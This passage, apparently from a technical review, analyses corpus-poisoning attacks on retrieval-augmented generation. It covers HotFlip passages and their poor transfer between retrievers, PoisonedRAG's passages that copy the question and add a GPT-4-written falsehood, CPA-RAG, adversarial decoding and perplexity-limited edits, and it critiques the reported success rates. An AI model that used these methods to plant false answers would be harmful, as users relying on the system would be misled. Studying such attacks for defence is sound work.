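All of the successes so far came from optimising passages against the same retriever the attacker targeted. These passages almost always fail against a different retriever. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% between closely related models, such as Contriever and its fine-tuned version, and no transfer between model families. When BM25 ranked the collection, none of the fifty passages optimised against Contriever reached the top 20 for any question.

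Later tests also found that optimised passages rarely transfer between retrievers. In the 2025 reproduction, most transfers among seven retrievers had a success rate of 0.0%. The 2026 study tested every pairing of its eight retrievers on three question sets, with fifty passages each time, and the success rate was below 1% for every transfer. Even Contriever, which is easy to attack directly, was almost immune to passages optimised against the other retrievers.

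In *VerTox*, Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure, the share of queries for which the poisoned passage ranks first. They optimised HotFlip passages against SimLM and tested them on five other ranking models, including a commercial one from Cohere. On each of the five, the passages ranked first for an average of 1% of queries or less, no better than genuine documents with 30% of their tokens replaced at random. This is weaker evidence of poor transfer than it looks, because the passages ranked first for only 2% to 8% of queries on SimLM itself. Still, text that a language model wrote from a prompt transferred far better in the same test.

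The usual explanation is that each retriever has its own vector space. That is true but incomplete. Suppose a second retriever produced the same vectors as the first, only rotated by a matrix $R$. Rotation preserves dot products:

$$(Rq)^{\top}(Rp) = q^{\top}R^{\top}Rp = q^{\top}p.$$

Two retrievers can assign completely different coordinates to the same texts and still rank every passage identically, in which case every poisoned passage would transfer from one to the other. Transfer depends less on the coordinates than on whether the retrievers agree about which texts are close to which questions.

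Training gives them good reason to agree about ordinary text, since both learn to place questions near passages that answer them. It gives them little reason to agree about a jumble of word fragments, because neither has seen anything like it. A rough way to write this is to split each retriever's score into a shared part and a private part:

$$s_A(q,a) = r(q,a) + \varepsilon_A(q,a), \qquad s_B(q,a) = r(q,a) + \varepsilon_B(q,a).$$

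Here $r$ is the relevance that any competent retriever would detect, and $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are effects specific to retrievers A and B. A search that tests hundreds of thousands of candidates against A will keep those with an unusually large $\varepsilon_A$, but it does not raise $\varepsilon_B$.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passage needs a score of 0.70 to reach the top 20 on either of two retrievers, A and B. A jumbled passage reaches it on A with 0.80, made up of 0.35 that it would score on both retrievers and 0.45 that is specific to A. On B the retriever-specific part might be only 0.02, so the passage would score 0.37 and rank far down the list. A relevant, readable passage with a shared part of 0.75 would reach the top 20 on both, even if each retriever's quirks moved its score by a few hundredths.

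Li and colleagues suggested in 2025 that passages transfer poorly between retrievers because the retrievers' token embeddings, the vectors for individual vocabulary entries, differ. These differences probably contribute, but the fine-tuned version of Contriever started with the same token embeddings as the original and passages still barely transferred between the two, so the rest of the network must matter as well. Differences in vocabulary may also contribute. Passages optimised against DIVER mixed pieces of English words with Chinese, Turkish and German, which a retriever with a mostly English vocabulary would split into quite different tokens. Jumbled passages do poorly against BM25 for a simpler reason, because they contain few of the query's words.

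An attacker therefore can't use one set of passages against every retriever. But if anyone can download the target's retriever, or query it as they can OpenAI's, the attacker can run the search again on that model. The attacker could also train a copy of the retriever from its outputs and optimise passages against the copy. The 2026 study left out such attacks because a poor copy would make the target look safer than it is, but describes them as an open threat.

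### From being retrieved to changing the answer

The third claim is the easiest to confirm. Zou and colleagues compared their attack with two that rely entirely on token swaps: the corpus poisoning attack of Zhong and colleagues, and GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou's team adapted to optimise a passage so that the language model would give the target answer.

| Question set | Corpus poisoning: F1 | Corpus poisoning: answer success | GCG: F1 | GCG: answer success |
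|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.99 | 1% | 0.0 | 2% |
| HotpotQA | 1.0 | 1% | 0.0 | 1% |
| MS MARCO | 0.97 | 3% | 0.0 | 2% |

F1 combines the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned with the share of poisoned passages that the system retrieves. When the attacker adds five passages per question and the system retrieves five, these shares are equal, so an F1 of 0.99 means that nearly all the retrieved passages were poisoned.

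Each attack failed to meet the condition that its score left out. The corpus poisoning passages pushed out the genuine ones but contained no claim for the language model to repeat. The GCG passages never reached the model, so the occasional target answers in the GCG column were probably the model's own mistakes, and the comparison can't show whether the passages would have worked if they had reached it.

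Passages that contain optimised tokens can still change the answer. In the white-box version of their own attack, Zou and colleagues optimised only the opening of each passage and followed it with a false statement written by a language model. This attack produced the target answer for 97% of Natural Questions queries.

Zhong and colleagues tested passages that each began with a fixed sentence of misinformation, and the results fall between these cases. The retrieval success rate was 11.7% with one passage and 59.6% with ten. The team concluded from these rates that users would see the message after two or three queries. That is fair for ten passages, where it would take about 1.7 queries on average, but with one passage it would take about 8.5.

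The test also examines only the list of results, not the answers generated from them. A person reading that list would see the message, but an unrelated conspiracy theory doesn't help a language model answer a question about basketball. A passage retrieved for many different questions can state only a few answers, so its breadth does little to help an attacker change specific answers. The exception is an attacker who wants the same response to every question, such as a refusal to answer.

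### Cut-up documents and reworded questions

According to *Confundo*, existing attacks succeed only when documents are short enough to avoid being cut into chunks. An attacker who can submit a 50-token passage as its own document can usually avoid this problem, because few systems use chunks that small. It matters more if the attacker has to hide the passage in a longer page, because the chunk might then contain a lot of other text or only part of the optimised string.

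There is little evidence on how chunking affects purely token-optimised text. When Zhong and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned Contriever with fifty passages of just 10 tokens each, the passages reached the top 20 for 63.5% of questions. A short string can therefore be enough, but the attack had optimised those 10 tokens together, and a 10-token piece of a longer string might do much worse. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), which proposes two defences at the retrieval stage, includes a HotFlip attack that spreads its tokens through a document. Chunking would presumably hurt that version most, since it would separate tokens that the attacker had optimised together.

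Rewording the question seems less of a problem for a broad attack than for one tailored to a single question. Zhong and colleagues' passages worked against Contriever on entirely new questions, which is a harder test than paraphrasing old ones. *Confundo*'s criticism applies better to tailored passages, but even there the results are mixed. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested a paraphrasing defence that presumably rewords the question and leaves the documents alone, since the paper groups it with changes to prompts and retrieval. Under this defence, the answer success rate of Zou and colleagues' white-box attack went from 64% to 63%, and that of an attack using AGGD rose from 51% to 60%. Both attacks combine optimised tokens with a readable false statement, which may be why they kept working.

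The defence worked much better against AgentPoison, an attack that depends on a particular trigger phrase in the question. AgentPoison's success rate fell from 99% to 48%, probably because paraphrasing often removed or altered the trigger. In the benchmark, attacks also worked less well in conversations, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier exchanges before it searches.

Rewording a question also affects the retrieval of genuine passages. In the 2026 study, replacing one word of an MS MARCO query with a synonym lowered ordinary retrieval quality by 22% to 27%, depending on the retriever, and paraphrasing lowered it by 13% to 20%. A poisoned passage has to outrank its competitors, so it could become less similar to a reworded question and still keep its rank if its competitors lose more similarity. The study did not test reworded questions and poisoned passages together.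 *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) prepares for rewording by optimising each passage over several versions of the question at once.

Rewording should weaken a jumbled passage more than a fluent one, because the jumbled passage's score depends on exact tokens and it has no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve. *RAGPart & RAGMask* uses this idea as a baseline defence, paraphrasing documents before retrieval in the hope of disrupting any poisoned text. The drawback is that the system has to rewrite every document, including the genuine ones.

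## Passages written by prompting a language model

An attacker can ask a language model to write a readable passage that supports a false answer. Zou and colleagues built PoisonedRAG on this idea in 2024, and USENIX Security published it in 2025. The attack uses no token swaps in the part of the passage that makes the false claim, and its black-box version uses none at all.

### One part for the retriever, one for the answer

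PoisonedRAG joins two pieces of text end to end:

$$p = s \oplus i.$$

The opening $s$ is there to meet the retrieval condition, and the false statement $i$ is there to meet the generation condition.

To produce the false statement, the attacker gives GPT-4 the question and the wrong answer and asks for about 30 words that support that answer. The attacker then tests the text on its own and, if it doesn't produce the wrong answer, requests another, up to 50 attempts. On average, a passage took only 1.6 requests on Natural Questions, 1.2 on HotpotQA and 2.7 on MS MARCO.

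In the black-box version, the opening is an exact copy of the question. A passage about Port Ellery would begin with the question of what year the lighthouse opened to visitors, followed by a sentence or two of ordinary prose stating that it opened in 1991. The white-box version also starts from the question, but HotFlip then replaces tokens in it, which leaves the opening jumbled. HotFlip took about 26 seconds per passage, while copying the question takes almost no time.

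Zou and colleagues chose 100 target questions at random from each question set. All were closed questions, which have a specific factual answer such as a name or a date. GPT-4 generated a wrong answer for each, and the team checked the wrong answers by hand. The attacker added five passages per question. Contriever retrieved the top five passages, and PaLM 2, a Google model, answered from them. Without the attack, PaLM 2 correctly answered 70% of the targets from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO.

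| Question set | Texts in collection | Black-box: answer success | Black-box: F1 | White-box: answer success | White-box: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 0.96 | 97% | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 1.0 | 94% | 1.0 |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 91% | 0.89 | 90% | 0.94 |

Access to the retriever's parameters improved retrieval slightly on two datasets but did not raise the answer success rate on any dataset. On HotpotQA, the white-box attack's success rate was five points lower. The team suspects that HotFlip's swaps, which jumble the opening of the passage, sometimes disturb its meaning, and that a readable copy of the question helps the language model connect the false statement with what the user asked.

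The black-box attack succeeded on 88% to 98% of questions with seven other answering models, including GPT-4 and several versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The model that writes the passages doesn't have to be strong. When LLaMA-2-7B wrote them, given two worked examples, the attack succeeded against PaLM 2 on 92% of Natural Questions targets and 79% of MS MARCO targets.

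The black-box passages also worked on other retrievers without adjustment. On Natural Questions, their F1 was 0.96 with Contriever, 0.98 with its fine-tuned version and 0.96 with ANCE, whereas token-optimised passages almost never transfer between these models. This is consistent with different retrievers scoring ordinary text similarly.

Because these rates come from string matching, Zou and colleagues also judged the Natural Questions responses by hand. The rate rose from 97% to 98% with PaLM 2 but fell from 97% to 92% with GPT-4. In two cases, GPT-4 had written the passage in natural prose but hedged its false claim. One passage set the claim in an alternate universe. When answering, GPT-4 repeated that framing and then gave the true answer, but string matching still counted the response as a success. The other passage mentioned the correct name of a chemical before the false one, and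 the answering model picked the correct name.

### How far the false statement gets on its own

The copied question could be responsible for most of this success. One can measure its contribution by comparing the full passages with the false statements alone, the baseline that Zou and colleagues call the disinformation attack.

| Question set | F1 with question | F1 without | Answer success with question | Answer success without |
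|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.96 | 0.48 | 97% | 69% |
| HotpotQA | 1.0 | 0.99 | 99% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 0.89 | 0.36 | 91% | 57% |

An F1 of 0.48 means that, on average, 2.4 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned. That is a lot for text not tuned for a retriever, in a collection of 2.7 million passages. The likely reason is that GPT-4's prompt included the question, so the text names the same people and things and addresses it directly. Even so, the question prefix doubled the F1 on Natural Questions and multiplied it by about 2.5 on MS MARCO.

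The attack needed no prefix on HotpotQA. Questions in that dataset typically combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, so each genuine passage tends to cover only part of the question. GPT-4's text covers the whole question in about 30 words, and the genuine passages it competes with are probably weaker matches.

Answer success fell less than retrieval because the language model doesn't need five false passages to go wrong. The team varied the number of poisoned passages among the five and measured the answer success rate each time:

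| Poisoned passages in the top five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

These passages included the question prefix, so they are only a rough guide to how the bare statements would perform, but the results match quite well. On MS MARCO the bare statements took an average of 1.8 places, and their success rate of 57% lies between the rates for one and two poisoned passages. On Natural Questions they took 2.4 places, and their success rate was somewhat below the rate for two, as one would expect if the retriever returned none of them for some questions and all five for others. So once retrieved, the model's prose seems about as persuasive without the question as with it. Leaving out the prefix mainly makes the passages less likely to be retrieved.

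An appendix to the same paper reports a conflicting result. In the white-box experiments, the false statement alone had an F1 of 0.93 on Natural Questions and an answer success rate of 51%. Both versions of the attack generate the statement in the same way, so removing the opening should leave equivalent text, and the paper doesn't explain why the numbers differ so much. *CPA-RAG* reran the baseline with GPT-4o as the answering model and obtained F1 scores of 0.48 on Natural Questions and 0.36 on MS MARCO, with answer success rates of 67% and 56%. This supports the lower retrieval figures, but the scores match them to two decimal places, which suggests that the researchers reused the original passages. The rerun is therefore weak evidence about freshly written ones.

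### Whether retrievers favour model-written text

Retrievers may also have ranked the false statements higher because a language model wrote them. Several studies have found that neural retrievers rank a passage written by a language model above a human-written passage with the same meaning, a tendency known as source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) links this bias to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable wording is, and argues that retrievers built on pretrained language models overrate documents with predictable wording. If so, fluency alone would raise the rank of a passage written by prompting a language model.

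More recent work suggests that the bias depends on how the retriever was trained. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets that pair human-written passages with rewrites by a language model. For each source $c$, human or model, they calculated its weighted share of the top five places:

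$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\,[\text{passage } i \text{ comes from } c]}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the model's share from the human share gives a score between −1 and 1, and a negative score means the retriever favours model-written text. If model-written passages take the first two places and human-written ones the other three, the score is about −0.11, because the top places count for more.

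Five of the retrievers were trained on questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. All five had negative scores on all 14 datasets, although some of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. The other eight, which were general-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without relevance labels, had mixed results.

Contriever belongs to the mixed group, and it is the default retriever in PoisonedRAG's experiments. Its preferences line up with how well the bare false statements did there:

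| Question set | Contriever's score | F1 of the bare false statements |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | +0.280 | 0.36 |
| Natural Questions | +0.186 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | −0.273 | 0.99 |

Across the three question sets, the more Contriever favoured model-written text, the more often it retrieved the false statements. Three sets are too few to establish a connection, and the experiments used different kinds of text, since one rewrote genuine passages and the other composed new text around a question. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, Contriever favoured human writing, so a bias toward model-written text can't explain why it retrieved so many false statements there, though it may have contributed on HotpotQA.

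Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested how training affects a retriever's preference between human-written and model-written text. They compared how well a retriever ranked the human and model versions of the relevant passages and expressed the difference as a percentage, with negative values favouring the model. At the top rank on a version of Natural Questions, Contriever scored +17.7% before fine-tuning and −22.6% after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. Fine-tuning it instead on the human-written passages of the test collection gave +96.4%, and fine-tuning on a language model's rewrites of the same passages gave −49.7%. The preference evidently comes from the training data and can favour either kind of text.

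Huang and colleagues found a possible reason why training on MS MARCO, which contains human writing, can lead retrievers to favour model-written text. Passages labelled as relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and model-written text differs from human text in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to use these features as a shortcut to relevance will also favour model-written text.

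They tested this by training retrievers with different examples of irrelevant passages. When these were passages marked as relevant to other questions, so that style could not separate the two groups, the average score was −0.023. When they came from the general collection, it was −0.109. They acknowledge that changing the examples also changes other things, such as how hard they are to tell apart, so the experiment doesn't isolate style completely.

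Perplexity explains little of the effect by itself. Across about 57.6 million pairs of questions and documents, its correlation with the retrieval score ranged from −0.021 to −0.033 for the five retrievers trained on relevance labels. Lower perplexity went with higher scores, but the strongest correlation accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl compared human and model versions of the same passage, measuring how often the version with lower perplexity, computed through the retriever's own encoder, also received the higher score. On a set of scientific claims, the rate for Contriever was 42.2% before fine-tuning and 46.1% after it, compared with 50% for guessing. These results make low perplexity an unlikely main cause of the bias that *Perplexity Trap* set out to explain, though they don't disprove the bias itself.

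*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that keyword methods such as BM25 do not consistently rank either human-written or LLM-written text higher. Dense retrievers trained on relevance labels probably rank prompt-written passages slightly higher. ANCE, for example, scored −0.042 on Natural Questions and −0.020 on HotpotQA. A bias of this size might decide which of two equally relevant passages ranks first, but writing the passage around the question, or copying the question into it, seems to matter much more.

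### Replacing the copied question with synonyms

The question prefix makes the black-box passages stand out, because all five passages for a question open with the same sentence and few genuine documents open that way. Zou and colleagues also tried their white-box attack with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, instead of HotFlip. Because the replacements keep the meaning, the opening should remain readable. The table gives the answer success rate, with F1 in brackets.

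| Question set | Question copied unchanged | HotFlip | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% (0.96) | 97% (1.0) | 93% (0.91) |
| HotpotQA | 99% (1.0) | 94% (1.0) | 98% (0.99) |
| MS MARCO | 91% (0.89) | 90% (0.94) | 84% (0.84) |

Compared with HotFlip, using synonyms lowered answer success by four points on Natural Questions and six on MS MARCO, but raised it by four on HotpotQA. The search took two to three times as long because far fewer words qualify as replacements. So a search that has to preserve meaning can still produce effective passages when it starts from the question, which is already natural text and close to the target.

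However, TextFooler's F1 was slightly lower than that of an unchanged copy of the question on all three datasets, which is odd because its search starts from the question and tries to raise similarity. Its only plausible benefit is that the opening of the passage no longer matches the question word for word.

### Several writers and a panel of retrievers

*CPA-RAG* describes a black-box attack that gives up the two-part design and works the question into the prose. It has three stages:

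1. One of several language models, picked at random, drafts a passage that supports the wrong answer. The models are GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, which is made by Alibaba. The attacker keeps a draft only if it leads a model to the wrong answer and the response doesn't also contain the right one.
2. Randomly chosen models rewrite the draft, placing the question's content inside the passage instead of in front of it.
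3. Three retrievers that anyone can download, Contriever, ANCE and DPR, score the similarity between each rewrite and the question. A rewrite survives if its average score is roughly what the text would get with the question copied in front, and if it still produces the wrong answer.

The attack uses no gradients, and the retrievers only evaluate the candidate passages. The language models write all the text, so every candidate starts out as ordinary prose. The paper reports that its passages have lower perplexity and less repetition than PoisonedRAG's.

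With Contriever and GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 92% of Natural Questions targets, compared with 83% for black-box PoisonedRAG. Both attacks succeeded on 86% of MS MARCO targets and 100% of HotpotQA targets. Averaged over eight answering models, the attack's success rate was about five percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's on Natural Questions, about two points higher on MS MARCO and about the same on HotpotQA. When the system retrieved ten passages, leaving room for at least five genuine ones, the average difference was between three and six points on all three datasets.

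The nine-point lead is uncertain for two reasons. First, each figure rests on the same 100 questions that PoisonedRAG used. If the two attacks had been tested on separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points, and a nine-point gap would only approach the usual threshold for significance. Second, PoisonedRAG did worse in the rerun than in the original tests. With GPT-3.5 as the answering model, Zou and colleagues reported 92% on Natural Questions, while *CPA-RAG* reported 83% for the rerun. The new attack scored 92% with that model, so it beat the rerun but only matched PoisonedRAG's published result. A different version of GPT-3.5 could explain the rerun's lower score.

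The lead also depends on the retriever. These are the answer success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, with PoisonedRAG's black-box result first in each pair:

| Retriever | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 76% / 77% | 83% / 92% | 70% / 81% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 74% / 69% | 86% / 87% | 55% / 68% |
| ANCE | 77% / 70% | 86% / 86% | 60% / 72% |

When the system retrieved five passages, the new attack had a clear lead only on Contriever. On the other two retrievers, it was behind when the system retrieved one passage and well ahead when it retrieved ten. Its advantage was therefore most consistent when the model received several genuine passages along with the poisoned ones.

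The paper also reports a "toxicity efficiency score", which is answer success divided by F1. The paper treats a high score as a sign that the attack manipulates retrieval more strongly. The score can't show this, because it reflects only the difference in answer success when two attacks have the same F1, and it rises if retrieval gets worse while answer success stays the same.

### Judges, writers and targets that overlap

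The attack uses Contriever and ANCE both as judges of passages and as target retrievers. A black-box attack assumes the attacker doesn't know the target system, which isn't true when the same retriever fills both roles. One ablation (a test that removes part of a method) avoids this overlap by using DPR as the only judge. It used the small Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model, and F1 is again in brackets.

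| Retriever attacked | All three judges | DPR only |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 97% (0.95) | 93% (0.80) |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 99% (0.96) | 96% (0.91) |
| ANCE | 94% (0.89) | 88% (0.77) |

The passages clearly transferred to retrievers that had not been used to select them, though F1 fell moderately, by 0.05 to 0.15. Answer success fell less, but Qwen2.5-7B is easily misled (PoisonedRAG reached 96% against it), so the drop might have been larger with a more resistant model. *CPA-RAG* claims that the choice of judge changes answer success by less than three points, but its own results contradict this. Against ANCE, answer success was 85% with Contriever as the only judge and 97% with ANCE itself.

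Copying the question did better at retrieval than any of these methods. PoisonedRAG's passages, which copy the question, had an F1 of at least 0.96 on all three retrievers without a judge. The panel of retrievers is useful only to an attacker who wants to avoid copying the question exactly.

Three of the eight answering models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen-Max, had also written passages for the attack. This doesn't seem to have inflated the results, since on Natural Questions the new attack's average lead over PoisonedRAG was about two points against those three models and about six against the other five. It is also unclear which model is used for the last check on each passage. The published algorithm calls it "TargetModel", while the text describes it only as a black-box model. If it is the model under attack, the attacker needs to query it, which PoisonedRAG's attacker never does.

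Another ablation used one writing model at a time. The figures are answer success rates on Natural Questions with five retrieved passages:

| Writing model | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Qwen-Max | LLaMA-2-7B | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max only | 51% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o only | 62% | 91% | 86% | 93% | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek only | 58% | 97% | 90% | 93% | 0.82 |
| All writers | 92% | 94% | 94% | 97% | 0.95 |

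GPT-4o seems harder to mislead than the other three models, which would explain the 51%. Even its own passages misled it for only 62% of questions, a lower rate than they achieved on any of the others. *CPA-RAG* instead attributes the 51% to a failure to transfer, on the view that a model writes passages that mislead that model but not others. But Qwen-Max's passages worked as well on DeepSeek and LLaMA-2-7B as on Qwen-Max. Without GPT-4o, the full method averages 95%, hardly better than the 94% for Qwen-Max's passages alone.

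Against GPT-4o, though, using several writers made a difference of at least 30 points. Retrieval explains little of that, because Qwen-Max and GPT-4o, each writing alone, had F1 scores close to the full method's. Perhaps five passages in different styles look more like independent sources than five from one writer. That can't be the full explanation, because PoisonedRAG's passages all came from GPT-4 and still reached 83% in the same paper's tests. With a single writer, the elaborate method did much worse than PoisonedRAG's simple one, and the paper doesn't explain why.

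### One question at a time

Both attacks require the attacker to know the target question in advance, and each passage supports one answer to it. Zou and colleagues measured the effect on other questions by running 1,000 Natural Questions queries that the attacker had not targeted. The black-box passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of these queries and changed none of the answers. The passages that appeared shared a subject with the query, such as *Star Wars*.

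This narrow reach helps an attacker who wants to plant one false claim, because other users will see nothing wrong. Targeting a whole subject would take many passages, though, since covering just 100 questions took 500.

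## Combining optimisation with a language model's own word choices

To change answers about a whole subject with only a few passages, an attacker needs each passage to rank highly for many queries. Zhang and colleagues tested whether prompting alone could produce such passages. They chose ten brand names, such as Netflix and Costco, and took 20 queries about each from MS MARCO. They asked GPT-4o for passages that mentioned the brand many times. With Contriever as the retriever, these passages reached the top ten for only 8% of queries.

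This was a weak form of prompting, because it only told GPT-4o to repeat a name, while PoisonedRAG's prompt includes the target question. The 8% shows that repeating the shared word isn't enough, but a prompt that listed typical queries might have done better.

### Choosing among likely next words

Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial decoding, a form of guided decoding, which builds a passage from left to right. A language model supplies several likely next tokens. The attacker adds each one to the text so far, measures how similar the result is to the target queries, and keeps the best few versions for the next step, a procedure known as beam search.

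Suppose an attacker is writing a passage about Port Ellery that ends with "the old" so far, and keeps two versions at each step. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Next word | Probability under the language model | Similarity of the text to the queries |
|---|---|---|
| "town" | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| "lighthouse" | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| "tower" | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| "museum" | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The search keeps "lighthouse" and "tower" and drops "town", the model's most likely word. Some word fragment might have scored 0.66, but the search never tests it because the model gives it almost no chance of following "the old". At the next step, the model proposes four continuations of each of the two texts, and the search keeps the best two of the eight. Keeping two versions helps because "tower" may lead to a better sentence than "lighthouse".

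Unlike HotFlip, guided decoding can only add tokens to the end of the text, and only from the model's list, so it can't go back and fix an early word that turns out badly. But the model can reuse its calculations for the text so far, whereas swapping a token in the middle of a passage changes the calculations for every later token.

For each of 30 tokens, Zhang and colleagues kept ten versions of the passage and took ten proposals for each, or about 3,000 candidates per passage. An earlier version of their paper gives 30 instead of ten for the number kept but reports the same retrieval results, so the real total may be nearer 9,000. The original HotFlip attack on retrievers tested up to 500,000. Zhang and colleagues' method took less than two minutes per passage on one graphics processor. An attacker who needs many passages could instead train a language model to write them directly, as Huang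 and colleagues did in *VerTox*.

### Why the search needs no gradient

HotFlip needs a gradient to narrow down the whole vocabulary. In guided decoding, the language model cuts the choice to about ten candidates, so the attacker can measure the similarity of each one directly. The attacker needs the embeddings the retriever returns, but not its parameters, and can use any downloadable language model to propose candidates.

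The wording improves because a language model supplies the candidates. Avoiding gradients is not enough to make the text fluent, since random token swaps, as in *TROPT*, also avoid them.

The mismatch between vocabularies is also no longer an obstacle, because the attacker passes each candidate to the retriever as plain text and needs only a score back. Words split across tokens can still cause a small problem. If the language model writes "lighthouse" as two tokens, the retriever first scores a text ending in "light", and the search may drop that text before the model adds "house".

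### Probable wording and readable wording

Zhang and colleagues compared adversarial decoding with BEAST, an earlier beam search that its developers had used to attack language models directly. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, describes BEAST's core as a loop that extends each text with tokens sampled from the model's own predictions and keeps the candidates with the lowest loss, a measure of how far they are from the attacker's goal. For corpus poisoning, Zhang and colleagues adapted BEAST to search for text highly similar to the queries.

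BEAST picks tokens that are probable given the preceding text, but it does not check whether the whole text makes sense. In the published samples, it repeats the brand name so often that the sentences become incoherent. Such text can still have low perplexity, probably because a language model assigns a higher probability to a name that has already appeared several times.

Adversarial decoding adds a readability score to the search. It gives each candidate to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that proposes the tokens, and asks whether the text is readable, yes or no. The score is

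$$r = \frac{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}{z_{\text{yes}} + z_{\text{no}}},$$

where $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's logits for the two answers, the raw scores from which it calculates probabilities. Logits of 21 and 19 give 2/40, or 0.05. Converted to probabilities, the same logits would give "yes" about 88%. Zhang and colleagues avoided probabilities because they changed too abruptly and made the search perform worse.

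For a fixed opening $p$ and a generated continuation $a$, the search maximises

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathrm{sim}(q, p \oplus a) + w \cdot \min(r, 0.05),$$

where $w$ sets the weight of readability. Because of the cap at 0.05, a text that is already readable enough gains nothing from becoming more so, and similarity alone decides between two such texts.

To check the score, the team generated texts at seven levels of $r$ and asked three student volunteers to rate them from 0 to 5. The average rating rose from 1.55 at −0.15 to 3.92 at 0.05, then only to 4.22 at 0.15, so the cap is about where people stop noticing much improvement. GPT-4o gave lower ratings, averaging 2.10 at the cap. However, these texts had no retrieval target, and a passage that must also be retrieved may read worse at the same score.

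In the brand tests, the adversarial decoding search optimised only similarity and readability, although *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which traces wrong answers back to poisoned text, describes the method as optimising for retrieval and generation jointly. The fixed opening, which gave an opinion of the brand and told the model to repeat it, was meant to meet the generation condition. When a poisoned passage reached the top five, three answering models expressed the planted opinion in 66% to 88.5% of cases.

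### What readability costs

For each brand, the attacker collected training queries, divided them into three groups by similarity, and built one passage per group. The retrieval success rates were as follows:

| Retriever and method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, GPT-4o prompting | 2.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Contriever, BEAST | 24.0% | 43.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
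| Contriever, adversarial decoding | 18.4% | 36.0% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| GTE-Qwen2, BEAST | 7.0% | 15.0% | 24.0% | 41.0% |
| GTE-Qwen2, adversarial decoding | 7.0% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 41.0% |

Passages from both forms of guided decoding did far better than the GPT-4o passages. Also requiring readability lowered the top-ten result by about six points on Contriever but did not lower it on GTE-Qwen2, a newer retriever built from a language model.

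Ten brands are too few to show that the loss is generally this small. If the two methods had been tested on separate samples of 200 queries, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.8 points, so the gap of 6.2 points could be due to chance. The uncertainty may be larger, because the 20 queries about each brand all depend on the same three passages. It is also unclear whether the two methods were tested on the same queries. A rate of 60.8% doesn't correspond to a whole number of queries out of 200, though all four of adversarial decoding's Contriever figures would correspond to whole numbers out of 250.

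Targeting brands also makes the task easier, because every target query contains the brand name and the search can build passages around it. Queries about a medical condition or a political dispute may have no word in common, so the passages might cover fewer of them.

The earlier version of the paper also acknowledges that the passages do not transfer well between retrievers, but gives no figures, and the published version omits the point. Poor transfer would be unsurprising, because the search still selects partly for one retriever's quirks.

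### Making existing misinformation easier to retrieve

The same study includes a test that doesn't depend on brand names. Zhang and colleagues took 20 documents from a collection of fake news and had GPT-4o summarise each document's topic in two words, then write 20 queries about that topic without using the document. The attacker used ten of the queries to build a 30-token suffix for the document, and the team tested the suffix on the other ten. The figures are retrieval success rates before and after adding the suffix.

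| Retriever | Top 1 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.5% → 23.5% | 8.5% → 39.0% |
| GTE | 12.0% → 27.0% | 18.0% → 42.5% |
| GTE-Qwen2 | 12.5% → 31.5% | 18.0% → 48.5% |

Optimised text can therefore make an existing document much easier to find, even for queries the attacker hadn't seen. It probably helped that these documents were already on the right subject, unlike the fixed sentence of misinformation that Zhong and colleagues used.

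Zhang and colleagues did not test an ordinary sentence of the same length as the suffix. Any sentence that names the topic might raise a document's rank, so the results do not show how much of the suffix's gain came from the guided search.

### Editing a genuine passage under a perplexity limit

Two hybrid methods from 2026 swap tokens in text that is already fluent. Both write each passage for a single question, so they lose the wider coverage of questions that adversarial decoding is designed to achieve.

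Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, starts with the passage that already ranks first for the target question, adjusted to about 100 tokens. The attack edits this passage using the retriever's gradient, and its objective is

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d) - 0.1 \cdot \max(0, \mathrm{PPL}(d) - 50).$$

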